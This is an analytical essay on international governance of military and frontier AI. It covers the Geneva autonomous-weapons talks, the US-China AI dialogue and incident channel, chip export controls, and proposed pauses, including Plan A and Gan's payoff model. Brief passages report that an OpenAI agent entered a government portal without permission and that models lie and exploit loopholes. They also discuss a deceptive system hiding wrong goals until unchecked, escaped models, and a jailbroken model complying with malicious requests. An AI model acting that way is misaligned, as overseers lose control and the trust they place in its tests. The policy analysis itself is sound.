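| Mandate | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Austria, Brazil and five others | A binding protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Chair of the responsible committee | A binding protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
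| United States | A nonbinding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted on 21 November | An instrument of undecided legal force | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The United States had explained its position in a working paper of 4 November, quoted at length in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026). It argued that governments could adopt and update nonbinding rules faster as technology changed, and that such rules would not create separate legal regimes for countries that ratified a treaty and those that did not. It added that nobody had shown that autonomous weapons needed new prohibitions, and that autonomy, used well, could reduce the danger to civilians.

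The American timetable weakens the argument from speed. Washington wanted a first version by the end of 2029, one or two years after the other proposals would have produced a draft treaty. Ratification could then have taken years more, but the treaty's supporters were plainly trying to move faster than Washington was.

A protocol would have bound the United States only if it joined, so Washington could have let the others negotiate and stayed out. It chose not to, probably because a treaty that included many American allies could complicate joint operations and would give critics a legal standard for judging American weapons.

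#### How the text shrank

Løvold (2026) describes the negotiations almost hour by hour in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Løvold writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, but news agencies report the same result. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. By Thursday evening, all the operative parts of the committee chair's proposal were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. Someone had suggested "consider and formulate" instead of "negotiate", and "instrument" instead of "protocol".

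On Friday afternoon a new draft offered a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to explain, since the convention is already a framework. During the night the majority first accepted an instrument with binding and nonbinding provisions that states would presume to be a protocol, and then gave up that presumption. At about two in the morning the draft called on states to negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". This no longer required a treaty, but Russia still objected, reportedly to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Its chief delegate had reportedly insisted that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. By half past three the prohibitions were gone and "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate".

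The conference adopted that version. The expert group will meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027, and will write an instrument "by consensus". In 2028 it will report to the members and recommend whether to adopt the text as a binding protocol, but any member can block that recommendation too.

The group will build on a list of elements it adopted by consensus on 4 September. Under these elements, states would use autonomous weapons under responsible human command, limit the types of target and the area and duration of an attack, and keep the ability to stop the weapon where feasible. The International Committee of the Red Cross complained that the elements mostly restate existing law. It wanted a ban on weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict. That idea had wide support but was dropped during drafting.

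The conference president, Julien Thöni, told reporters that countries had "agreed to launch the elaboration of an international instrument", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). This is some progress, because the previous mandate covered only the elements of an instrument. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes the physicist and treaty campaigner Max Tegmark, who complained that states had agreed to "just talk about the issue, for the 14th year".

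#### Who blocked it

Løvold blames both Russia and the United States for the collapse, while Bot Mutiny, following the Guardian, attributes it to Russian objections alone. Russia did the blocking in the last hours, but the United States had opposed a treaty mandate from the beginning, and Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, also lists it among the opponents. Under a consensus rule, a government can keep quiet while another one refuses, so it is impossible to tell whether Washington would have accepted the two o'clock text if Moscow had.

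China's position is less obstructive and less demanding than it first looks. In 2018 its delegation supported a protocol against using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not against developing them. Its definition covered only weapons that are lethal, act without human intervention during the whole task, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that could exceed human expectations. Few militaries would want a weapon they could not stop, so China could support a ban on weapons that meet this definition and continue nearly all of its own work. By abstaining in October, China avoided joining the American and Russian refusals without committing itself to negotiate.

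### The understanding in Shenzhen

On 19 November, while delegates in Geneva were still negotiating the wording, Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen during a summit of Pacific economies. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne carried his remarks in a Reuters story, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

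Bessent first described the agreement as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then as saying that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". A drone that picks out and attacks a single truck on its own would break the first rule but probably not the second. The story quotes no Chinese official and mentions no written text that could show which version Xi accepted or what counts as major.

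Biden and Xi had reached a narrower understanding in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published summaries of the meeting, so each could hold the other to it. The statement covered only the decision itself, which very few people can make, and left out earlier steps such as the use of AI to judge whether an attack is under way. The United States gave up nothing by agreeing, because its policy since 2022 had gone further, keeping a human involved in every action critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision.

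The Shenzhen understanding covers much more of what armies do, but the public evidence for it is weaker, and it would be harder to apply. If a targeting system proposes 1,000 targets in a twelve-hour shift and one officer has to approve them, the officer has about 43 seconds for each. A human is involved in every strike, but the machine has in effect chosen the targets. Also, neither country could tell whether a person controlled the other's weapons, because a missile looks the same whoever approved its launch.

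The understanding also did not resolve the Geneva dispute. Bessent's second version would allow an officer to order an operation and send out weapons that then find their own targets. Bessent said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition" between the two countries. That helps explain why Washington accepted it in the same week that it opposed a treaty mandate.

### Why governments prefer to promise informally

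The political scientist Charles Lipson asked in *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?* (1991) why states so often avoid treaties even when they want to cooperate. Informal agreements are quick to make and easy to change, don't need ratification, and can stay secret. Lipson's examples include the end of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, when President Kennedy privately promised to remove American missiles from Turkey after Soviet missiles left Cuba. He kept the promise within six months, but he could hardly have made it in a treaty, which the Senate and American allies would have read.

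The same features make informal promises easy to abandon, as the Soviet Union showed when it dropped its nuclear testing pause in 1961. A government in a hurry may accept this risk, especially if it also wants to be able to leave.

In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal judge how "hard" an agreement is by whether it creates a legal obligation, how precise its rules are, and whether the parties have delegated interpretation and enforcement to a third party. Harder agreements make promises more believable, but they take longer to negotiate and restrict a state's freedom more, and states guard that freedom most closely in matters of security. Softer agreements help when nobody knows how a technology will develop, because the parties can learn before they commit.

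| Agreement | Legal obligation | Precision | Who judges compliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Yes, with six months' notice to leave | Numbers and places of missile sites | Each side, by satellite |
| Political declaration, 2023 | None | General good practice | Each state judges itself |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | None | One decision, on nuclear use | Nobody |
| Shenzhen understanding, 2026 | None known | "Major" actions, undefined | Nobody known |
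| Geneva mandate, 2026 | Undecided | Rules still to be written | Undecided |

Uncertainty is a good reason to begin with soft rules for military AI, since a definition written in 2023 might already miss the important systems. It is a weaker reason to refuse negotiations, because treaties can include review conferences and be amended. Abbott and Snidal's account also fits a less flattering explanation, which is that the leading state gains the most from vague rules because precise ones would restrict it the most.

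### Can a declaration restrain the strong?

The best case for declarations comes from nuclear weapons. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove tactical ones from its surface ships and attack submarines. The Soviet Union was breaking up, and he wanted it to collect its own warheads before it lost control of them. Mikhail Gorbachev replied with similar promises eight days later. The two countries withdrew thousands of weapons without a treaty, which would have taken years. The United States later accused Russia of not finishing the job, and there were no inspectors to settle the matter.

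Declarations can also become law. In October 1963 the UN General Assembly called on all countries not to put nuclear weapons into orbit, after the United States and the Soviet Union had both said they did not intend to. The Outer Space Treaty made this a binding ban in 1967, and the US Senate approved it unanimously. The Soviet Union still developed a missile whose warhead would come down before completing a full orbit, which arguably complied with the ban.

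In both cases the leading power gave up something it could spare. Bombs in orbit were less accurate and harder to control than missiles on the ground, and by 1991 the American navy had little use for short-range nuclear weapons. These examples show that a promise without legal force can hold when the leader already wants to keep it, but they are poor evidence that such a promise would limit a military technology the leader relies on.

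Critics object that declarations make strong states look restrained and so weaken the demand for binding limits. American officials said that Atoms for Peace made their position on nuclear weapons easier to defend abroad, and nonbinding rules may do the same for positions on military AI. In its 2024 submission on autonomous weapons, the United States counted 11 guiding principles and several reports among the Geneva group's achievements. A government can cite such a record, which grows as the talks continue, whenever somebody proposes a treaty.

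Løvold expects the treaty's supporters to look for another forum. Governments disappointed by the CCW's rules on landmines did this in 1997, when they negotiated a complete ban outside it, without a consensus rule. The United States, Russia and China never joined. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left the landmine treaty after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, because they decided it was too dangerous to give up a weapon Russia still had.

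## What the United States has accepted and refused on frontier AI

By December 2026 the United States had agreed with China to hold a dialogue about frontier AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. It had turned down most of what other governments proposed, including texts that would have required almost nothing of it.

### How far ahead the United States is

Estimates of the American lead are rough. Finke put it at around seven months. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published a policy paper called *2028* in May 2026. The paper says only that American systems are "at least several months ahead" of the best Chinese ones, and adds that such estimates are uncertain.

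Outsiders cannot easily measure models that companies keep to themselves. In April, Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners, and it says Chinese laboratories have also begun to hold back their best work. The true gap could therefore be larger or smaller than the published one.

The gap in computing power is much wider. Anthropic describes a large American lead in the quantity and quality of advanced AI chips. It cites a forecast that chips from China's Huawei will provide 4% as much computing power as those from America's Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. The forecast leaves out chips made by Google and Amazon, which would widen the gap, and foreign chips that Chinese companies buy or rent, which would narrow it. According to another study it cites, the United States will have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if Washington tightens its controls.

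The United States has a huge advantage in chips, but its models are so far only months ahead of China's. Anthropic's explanation is that Chinese laboratories have world-class researchers, evade export controls, and use distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one.

Neither gap gives the United States a decisive advantage. If China is seven months behind, its models can do in November what American models could do in April. Nothing American models did in those months gave Washington a way to disarm a nuclear power. Chips would matter more if AI systems did most AI research, because more chips would then mean more researchers. Anthropic expects this to happen and thinks the lead will compound. But even Anthropic dislikes the word "race", because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good.

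### From Paris to New Delhi

In September 2024, the Biden administration signed the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention would bind the United States only after ratification. Even then, it would hardly apply to the systems that might give a state an advantage over its rivals, because it excludes national defence and lets members exempt anything they do to protect national security.

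In February 2025, three weeks after Trump returned to office, the United States declined to sign the closing statement of an AI summit in Paris. About sixty countries, including China, signed it. The statement called for safe, open and inclusive AI but created no obligations. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. Britain also refused to sign, but complained that the text was too vague about global governance and national security.

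*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published that July, opens with Trump calling for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The administration complained that international bodies had promoted burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct, and told its diplomats to counter Chinese influence in those bodies. It also told American agencies to test frontier models for national security risks. So the administration accepted that these systems might be dangerous and should be checked, but only by the American government.

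On 24 September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". A day earlier, Trump had promised the General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system. That system would have addressed the convention's long-standing lack of inspectors, but it would not have placed any limit on AI.

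In February 2026 the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint forty experts to a scientific panel on AI, with only the United States and Paraguay voting no. But that same month the United States and China both endorsed the declaration of an AI summit in New Delhi.

| Date | Text or body | What it would require of the United States | American response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2024 | Council of Europe convention | Protection of rights, with national security exempt, if ratified | Signed |
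| February 2025 | Paris summit statement | Nothing binding | Refused |
| February 2026 | UN scientific panel | Nothing, since the panel only writes reports | Voted no |
| February 2026 | New Delhi declaration | Nothing binding | Endorsed |
| September 2026 | Dialogue and incident channel with China | Talks, and a channel without published rules | Agreed |

Fear of losing the lead doesn't explain this pattern well. A panel that writes reports would not slow any American laboratory, and the Paris statement was no more binding than the New Delhi one. The New Delhi text did say more about spreading AI's benefits, which suits a country that wants to export its AI. The administration also seems to have objected to the UN having any authority over AI. In January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international organisations, most of them unrelated to AI, so some of these refusals probably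 had little to do with AI either.

Trump's own position changed little during the year. At the Pacific leaders' summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He also said the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

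The most important thing the United States has accepted came out of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. In the weeks before the visit, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX then called for stricter regulation. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that Trump dismissed fears of human extinction as a "sick conspiracy" to help China. It also describes an OpenAI agent that got into an Australian government portal without permission in June.

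American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under Biden, and discussed it again shortly before Xi's visit. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) describes the later discussion as the first AI dialogue within the two countries' trade consultations. The presidents then agreed to continue the talks, and each government published its own account of the agreement. The American account is in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese account is in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

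| | White House | Chinese government |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The Trump administration prefers to call AI "super intelligence". Read literally, the term would restrict the American version to systems far beyond human ability, none of which may exist yet, but Trump uses it for AI in general. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two leaders agreed to use the term. The Chinese text doesn't use it. If the governments' accounts differ even on the name, an outsider should be careful about assuming that they agreed on anything the texts leave out.

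The texts contain almost nothing that would restrict either country. They require the two governments to talk at least once more and to set up a channel, but they set no deadline for the channel. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what one side would have to tell the other. Nearly two months later, the public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

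The United States and the Soviet Union made a stronger promise in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk nuclear war. The agreement roughly defined when each government had to speak. Under the 2026 texts, a government that lost control of an AI system could stay silent without breaking any published rule.

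The leader has a particular reason to stay silent about an escaped model. If an American model escaped from its developer, a warning to Beijing would reveal that the model existed and that its safeguards had failed. Washington would probably still send the warning if the model was attacking Chinese computers and Beijing might blame the American government. It would have much less reason to report an escape that it had contained and nobody else had noticed, although China could learn more about safety from the contained escape.

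Some people in China wanted firmer rules. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, proposed that the two countries first define a serious risk, then settle which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what should happen if a government failed to report one. In Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, which reprinted the proposal, someone close to the Chinese negotiators said that time had been short in September, so the two sides planned to take up specific issues in November. In a Caixin essay published on 24 November, Gilad Abiri argues that the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a system, because a reporting channel is useful only after something has gone wrong.

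Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent seemed to want something similar. On 10 November he said he expected the two countries to share best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But the same article reports that when Trump agreed to the channel, he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

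It is not clear that the November session took place. On 8 October, a reporter asked a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson for its date and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson suggested asking the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's news feed. With six days left in November, the caption to Abiri's essay still described the session as planned for that month. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, so the governments may have counted the presidents' conversation there as the session. That conversation produced the understanding about humans in military decisions, but EconoTimes found no agreed safety mechanism in the Chinese foreign ministry's account of it. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

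### Keeping the lead with chips

On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. American controls on these chips date from 2022, but a Chinese company that could not import a chip could often rent one in a data centre abroad. AsiaOne reports that the new measures also cover such data centres. Bessent said after the summit that "the remote access has been curtailed". He also said that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against cyberattacks using dangerous Chinese models.

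Chip controls help a leader stay ahead by restricting its rival rather than itself. They need no treaty or inspectors, and Washington can tighten or loosen them at will. They also seem to work. According to Anthropic, executives at leading Chinese laboratories say a shortage of chips is a main obstacle and blame the controls for it. A government with such a tool may feel less need for an agreement.

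It could also use the controls to get one, by offering chips in return for Chinese safety commitments and inspection. So far it has sold the chips for money instead. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China its second-tier chip, the H200, in return for 25% of the revenue. In November 2026 the H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence. Bessent noticed few Chinese orders for it and thought China was trying to develop its own chips, though he judged it many years behind. If Beijing does not want the chips Washington is willing to sell, they give Washington little leverage. Better chips might give it more, but selling them would give up part of the lead.

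The controls also strain relations with China. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists chips and export controls among the big disputes that the summit did not settle. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), analysts said the new restrictions would test the improvement in relations, but China did not call off the meeting over them.

### Would a wider lead make the leader more careful?

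Trump argues that the United States is ahead and that limits would slow it down and benefit China. McBride and Thierer added that China might cheat. The objection is strongest against a rule that American companies would obey but that nobody could verify in China, and much weaker against a duty to report accidents, which would not slow anyone down.

Anthropic argues that the United States should stay ahead of China because a close race would make safety work harder and less likely. With Chinese laboratories close behind, it thinks, companies in both countries would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. If the United States stops China from evading chip controls and distilling American models, Anthropic says it "may be possible to lock in a 12-24 month lead". It supports talks with Chinese experts,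 but expects the best results from them when the American lead is large.

The arithmetic supports part of this, since a pause of a given length uses up a smaller share of a larger lead. If a country seven months ahead stops for six months to test its systems while its rival continues, it has one month left. A country eighteen months ahead would still have a year.

But the leader has to want to use its lead to be cautious, and Anthropic's paper contains no promise that the United States would. Washington did not use its atomic monopoly or its lead in multiple-warhead missiles that way. American laboratories also compete with one another, and a wide lead over China would not relieve that pressure. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the controls it recommends, since they would hold back its Chinese competitors, though this doesn't make it wrong.

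Its evidence about Chinese safety practice is more persuasive. In 2025 only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations. When American government testers used a common method of getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. If models like that were the most capable in the world, criminals could do more damage. The figures are a good reason to want safer laboratories in the lead, and also a reason to want an agreement on testing, because a Chinese model with weak safeguards can hurt Americans even if it is seven months behind.

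A large lead could also give the United States more influence over how China develops AI while leaving the United States less reason to restrict itself. Anthropic's claim is about the influence over China, but anyone who wants equal rules should worry about the weaker reason for American restraint. Washington left the missile defence treaty once Moscow could no longer match an American shield.

Others think shared danger could lead to an agreement whatever the size of the lead. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in September that regulating the frontier would require cooperation between the United States and China, though he also wanted to prevent China from becoming the dominant AI power. Bessent described the dialogue as a guard against shared risks and misunderstandings. The danger has so far led to a channel for dialogue, but the American government has not agreed to give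 up any capability, perhaps because officials who expect to control their own systems see the main danger in other people's systems.

The Chinese account of the September visit has a similar emphasis. According to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the presidents had agreed to work together to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. Two governments can easily agree on this, because each can assume that the people misusing AI will be criminals or another government's officials.

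### What China proposes

China has asked for international rules more often than the United States has. In October 2023 it published a Global AI Governance Initiative, and in July 2025, three days after the American action plan appeared, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. A year later, at a conference in Shanghai, Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards. China also formed AI partnerships there with 28 nations, mostly from the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). When a reporter asked in September 2026 whether the dialogue with Washington would be enough to govern AI worldwide, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson answered that the UN should be the main channel (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

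The United States, the Soviet Union and China have each preferred the forum where they expected to win. In 1946, the United States could count on most UN members and wanted the majority to judge atomic violations, while the Soviet Union relied on its veto. Those positions have since reversed. China now has many supporters in the General Assembly, and the United States voted almost alone against the scientific panel.

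China's proposals only partly support the suspicion among American critics that it favours limits because it is behind. The suspicion is reasonable, since a country that is behind gains if the leader has to stop. But a government whose main aim was to hold American laboratories back would ask for a ceiling on the most powerful models, and China mostly asks for access, shared standards and help for poorer countries. The 2023 initiative does oppose technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain. The second phrase plainly refers to chip controls, which the United States uses to slow China down, and ending them is the clearest concession China wants from it.

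Asia Times reported that some Chinese commentators told readers Washington had asked for talks because it feared losing its lead. In September the Chinese leadership and state-backed media dismissed Amodei's warnings as fearmongering meant to give the United States the advantage.

Which suspicion is right depends on the rule. If American laboratories reached some level of capability in January and Chinese ones were due to reach it in August, a ceiling at that level would let China catch up by August. A freeze in January would stop both countries where they were, leaving China seven months behind. The Soviet Union, behind both times, understood the difference when it proposed abolishing the atomic bomb in 1946 but rejected a freeze on missiles in 1964.

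A better test of either government's sincerity is whether it would open its laboratories and data centres to inspection to get the rule it wants. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. Neither Xi nor Trump has publicly offered to let the other country carry out such inspections.

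## Proposed pauses and what the leader would gain from one

Fallout and the dead sheep in Utah gave Americans reason to fear their own weapons long before AI. But the government could remove most of the danger from fallout by testing underground, and it kept the bombs. A state that fears losing control of its AI can't remove the danger as easily, because the danger comes from the same capability that the state hopes will put it ahead.

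### Why a lead does not protect the leader

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who heads the AI Futures Project, compared AI with nuclear weapons in a July interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise. A country's own warheads are extremely unlikely to explode by accident, and no president could use them to become dictator of the United States. But he thinks that under current conditions advanced AI would more likely than not turn on the people who built it. It could also help someone seize power at home, as Katzke and Futerman feared.

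The leader reaches each dangerous level of capability first, when researchers have had the least time to learn how to control such systems. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a model that the economist Li Gan published in November 2026, a full-speed race between two countries has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, and the leader's own AI accounts for 67 of those 80 percentage points. These figures follow from the model's assumptions, but the imbalance has a general cause, which is that being ahead protects a country much better from its rival's AI than from its own.

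The leader could slow down even if its rival does not. In Gan's model, a 12-month pause spent on safety research lowers the risk from 80% to 29%, but the follower has caught up by the end of it. A less careful slowdown can increase the risk. Capping the monthly risk from the leader's systems raises the total risk to 97%, because the cap delays the leader late in the process, when AI is most dangerous, and lets a rival with weaker safety research catch up.

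*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that if the United States paused alone, it might have six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, so a leader that fears its own AI may still want a treaty. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Anthropic also thinks a meaningful pause would need several well-funded laboratories in several countries to take part.

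Chinese competition may put less pressure on the United States to move quickly than this suggests. The researcher Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in written testimony that Chinese policymakers aim to spread AI through industry and public services, rather than to build AI that matches people at every task. Chinese laboratories also learn a lot from American ones. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, since they would have weaker models to copy and less to steal. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it.

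### How large is the danger?

The draft agreement on superintelligence cites several estimates of the risk from AI. In 2023, Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on AI, put the chance of catastrophe at 20%. Dario Amodei has put it at between 10% and 25%. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI came to outperform people at every task. Under the invented payoffs used earlier, a confident leader accepts limits once the risk passes about 14%, so where the risk falls within this range could determine whether it accepts them.

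Other people, including Trump, think the danger is small or imaginary. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, has argued for years that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers can build systems without one. Séb Krier has publicly criticised Kokotajlo's proposals. In the discussion of *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A*, a defender of those proposals traced almost the whole dispute to whether superintelligence is real. Semafor reports that some supporters of faster progress dismiss the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity. In January, Amodei defended a view that is harder to reject. He thought disaster was plausible but not inevitable, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*.

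The evidence so far fits both views. AI models lie to users and exploit loopholes despite their developers' efforts to stop them, and an OpenAI agent has entered a government portal without permission. LeCun's side can answer that people noticed these failures and can fix them. Kokotajlo replies that the worst failures may stay hidden, because a capable system that knows it has the wrong goals has a reason to behave well until it no longer needs to. If he is right, good test results are weak evidence of safety.

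Outsiders also see little of what the companies know. An essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence, by someone at the AI evaluator METR, describes a months-long study of loss-of-control risk. Companies could redact anything they had shared, and at first only a small group at METR could discuss that information. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all said they did not use designs that let a model reason in a form people cannot read. But several companies have accidentally trained models on their written reasoning, which might teach a model to write what its trainers want to see.

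Many people inside the companies are worried too. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, a think tank in Washington. This evidence doesn't settle whether the risk is 2% or 50%, but it suggests that fear of a state's own AI is more than a pretext for holding the leader back, since many of the signers would presumably lose money in a slowdown.

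### What two proposals would require of the United States

The draft agreement of November 2025 comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that thinks superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. The agreement would ban any new training run above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, an open model from 2025, took about five times as many. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The agreement would also outlaw research leading towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades.

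Existing models could keep running, so the United States might keep some advantage in what it had already built. But its much larger supply of chips would no longer help it build better models, and the draft acknowledges that its plan "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". It argues that Washington should agree anyway, because governments do not accept anything like a 10% chance of extinction from other industries. It adds that a halt would also reduce unemployment, misuse and the danger of war, which might persuade people who do not fear extinction. That seems optimistic, since a government worried only about unemployment could try much less drastic measures.

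The other proposal lets AI advance much further before a pause. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, uses a story to present the course it recommends to governments, called Plan A. In the story, the United States and China make a deal in 2029. They let AI improve under joint supervision, pause in 2035 when it reaches the level of the best human experts, and use those systems to work out how to control better ones. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

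In the scenario, Washington offers China a joint slowdown because it believes, after several alarming new models, that it is losing control, and its analysts insist that slowing down alone would let China pull ahead. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains how the deal would work without trust. Each country would send auditors to the other's data centres and chip factories. The planners expect to find 98.5% of existing chips and think a project using the rest would need more than a decade to become dangerous.

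American companies would also publish nearly all their AI research as they did it. Kokotajlo wants other companies and countries to catch up, because he fears a world in which a few executives or one president controls all the best AI. So the plan would give the United States some protection against its own government and companies, but the METR employee wrote that it would mean giving up "a huge chunk" of the country's lead over China. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a supplement to the proposal, predicts that leading AI companies and much of the executive branch will oppose this openness. The planners put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5% to 20%, and Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of catastrophe even if it does.

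### Would China demand parity first?

One reader of Plan A objected that China would never agree to stop while its models were a year behind. China would insist on reaching the American level first, so the United States would have used up its lead by the end of the pause. One of the plan's authors replied that a secret Chinese project would have chips equivalent to about 500,000 H100s, compared with 200 million worldwide in 2029, about half of them used for AI research. The author added that by 2040, better detection would make everyone confident that no such project existed.

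This is a good answer to the fear that China would cheat, since the secret project would have about a two-hundredth of the computing power others were spending on research. But it does not show that the United States would stay ahead. Plan A largely gives China the parity the objection predicts, and says a lead would matter less once nobody was racing.

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Washington is least likely to accept the terms most likely to attract China, such as access to American algorithms and time to catch up. Beijing would see an agreement that kept the United States far ahead as containment.

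China might also see no need for a deal. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that China leads in batteries, industrial robots and electricity, and may not believe that being eight months behind in AI threatens it. One of Plan A's authors answered that if China did catch up, the United States would want a deal more, because the country falling behind usually has more reason to want one. That is probably true, but then the two governments may never want the same deal at the same time. The essay also criticizes Plan A for having no procedure for settling disputes, even though each country could cripple the other's computing. The planners would let governments bargain case by case.

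### How long a pause could last

A treaty helps the leader mainly by allowing a pause longer than a year. In Gan's model, a 12-month pause by both countries leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe, only slightly lower than the 29% when the leader pauses alone. The leader would lose its lead if it paused alone for longer, but a joint pause of 24 months cuts the risk to 7% and one of 36 months to 2.3%. All these figures assume that the first country to finish can protect the world from the other's AI. If it cannot, the risk after a 24-month joint pause is 79%.

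Whether a pause can last that long depends on how quickly a follower that cheats could catch up. The follower improves through its own research and through diffusion, or picking up ideas from the leader. Suppose it is 120 units behind and gains 20 a month, 16 from diffusion and 4 from its own research. At that rate it would catch up in six months. But if the leader stops, the follower has less left to learn as the gap narrows. At 60 units, diffusion adds only 8 a month, and closing the whole gap takes about 12 months. In Gan's full model, diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress. Nobody has measured this share; Gan calculated it to fit the six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project.

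The leader therefore has up to a year to discover that the follower is cheating and resume development. But this time shrinks during the pause, because both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so a follower that starts cheating later can catch up faster. It would need 8.6 months if it started a year into the pause and 5.7 months if it started after two years, even though its models would be no closer to the leader's than when the pause began.

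Inspectors have to catch cheating within that time often enough that a country expects to do better by keeping the pause. Gan assigns each country a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the pause and 1 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it succeeds and 1 if the other side catches it. If the chance of success is *p*, cheating has the higher expected payoff when 3.2*p* + (1 − *p*) is more than 2.5, or when *p* is above about 68%. Inspectors therefore need only about a 32% chance of catching the cheat in time.

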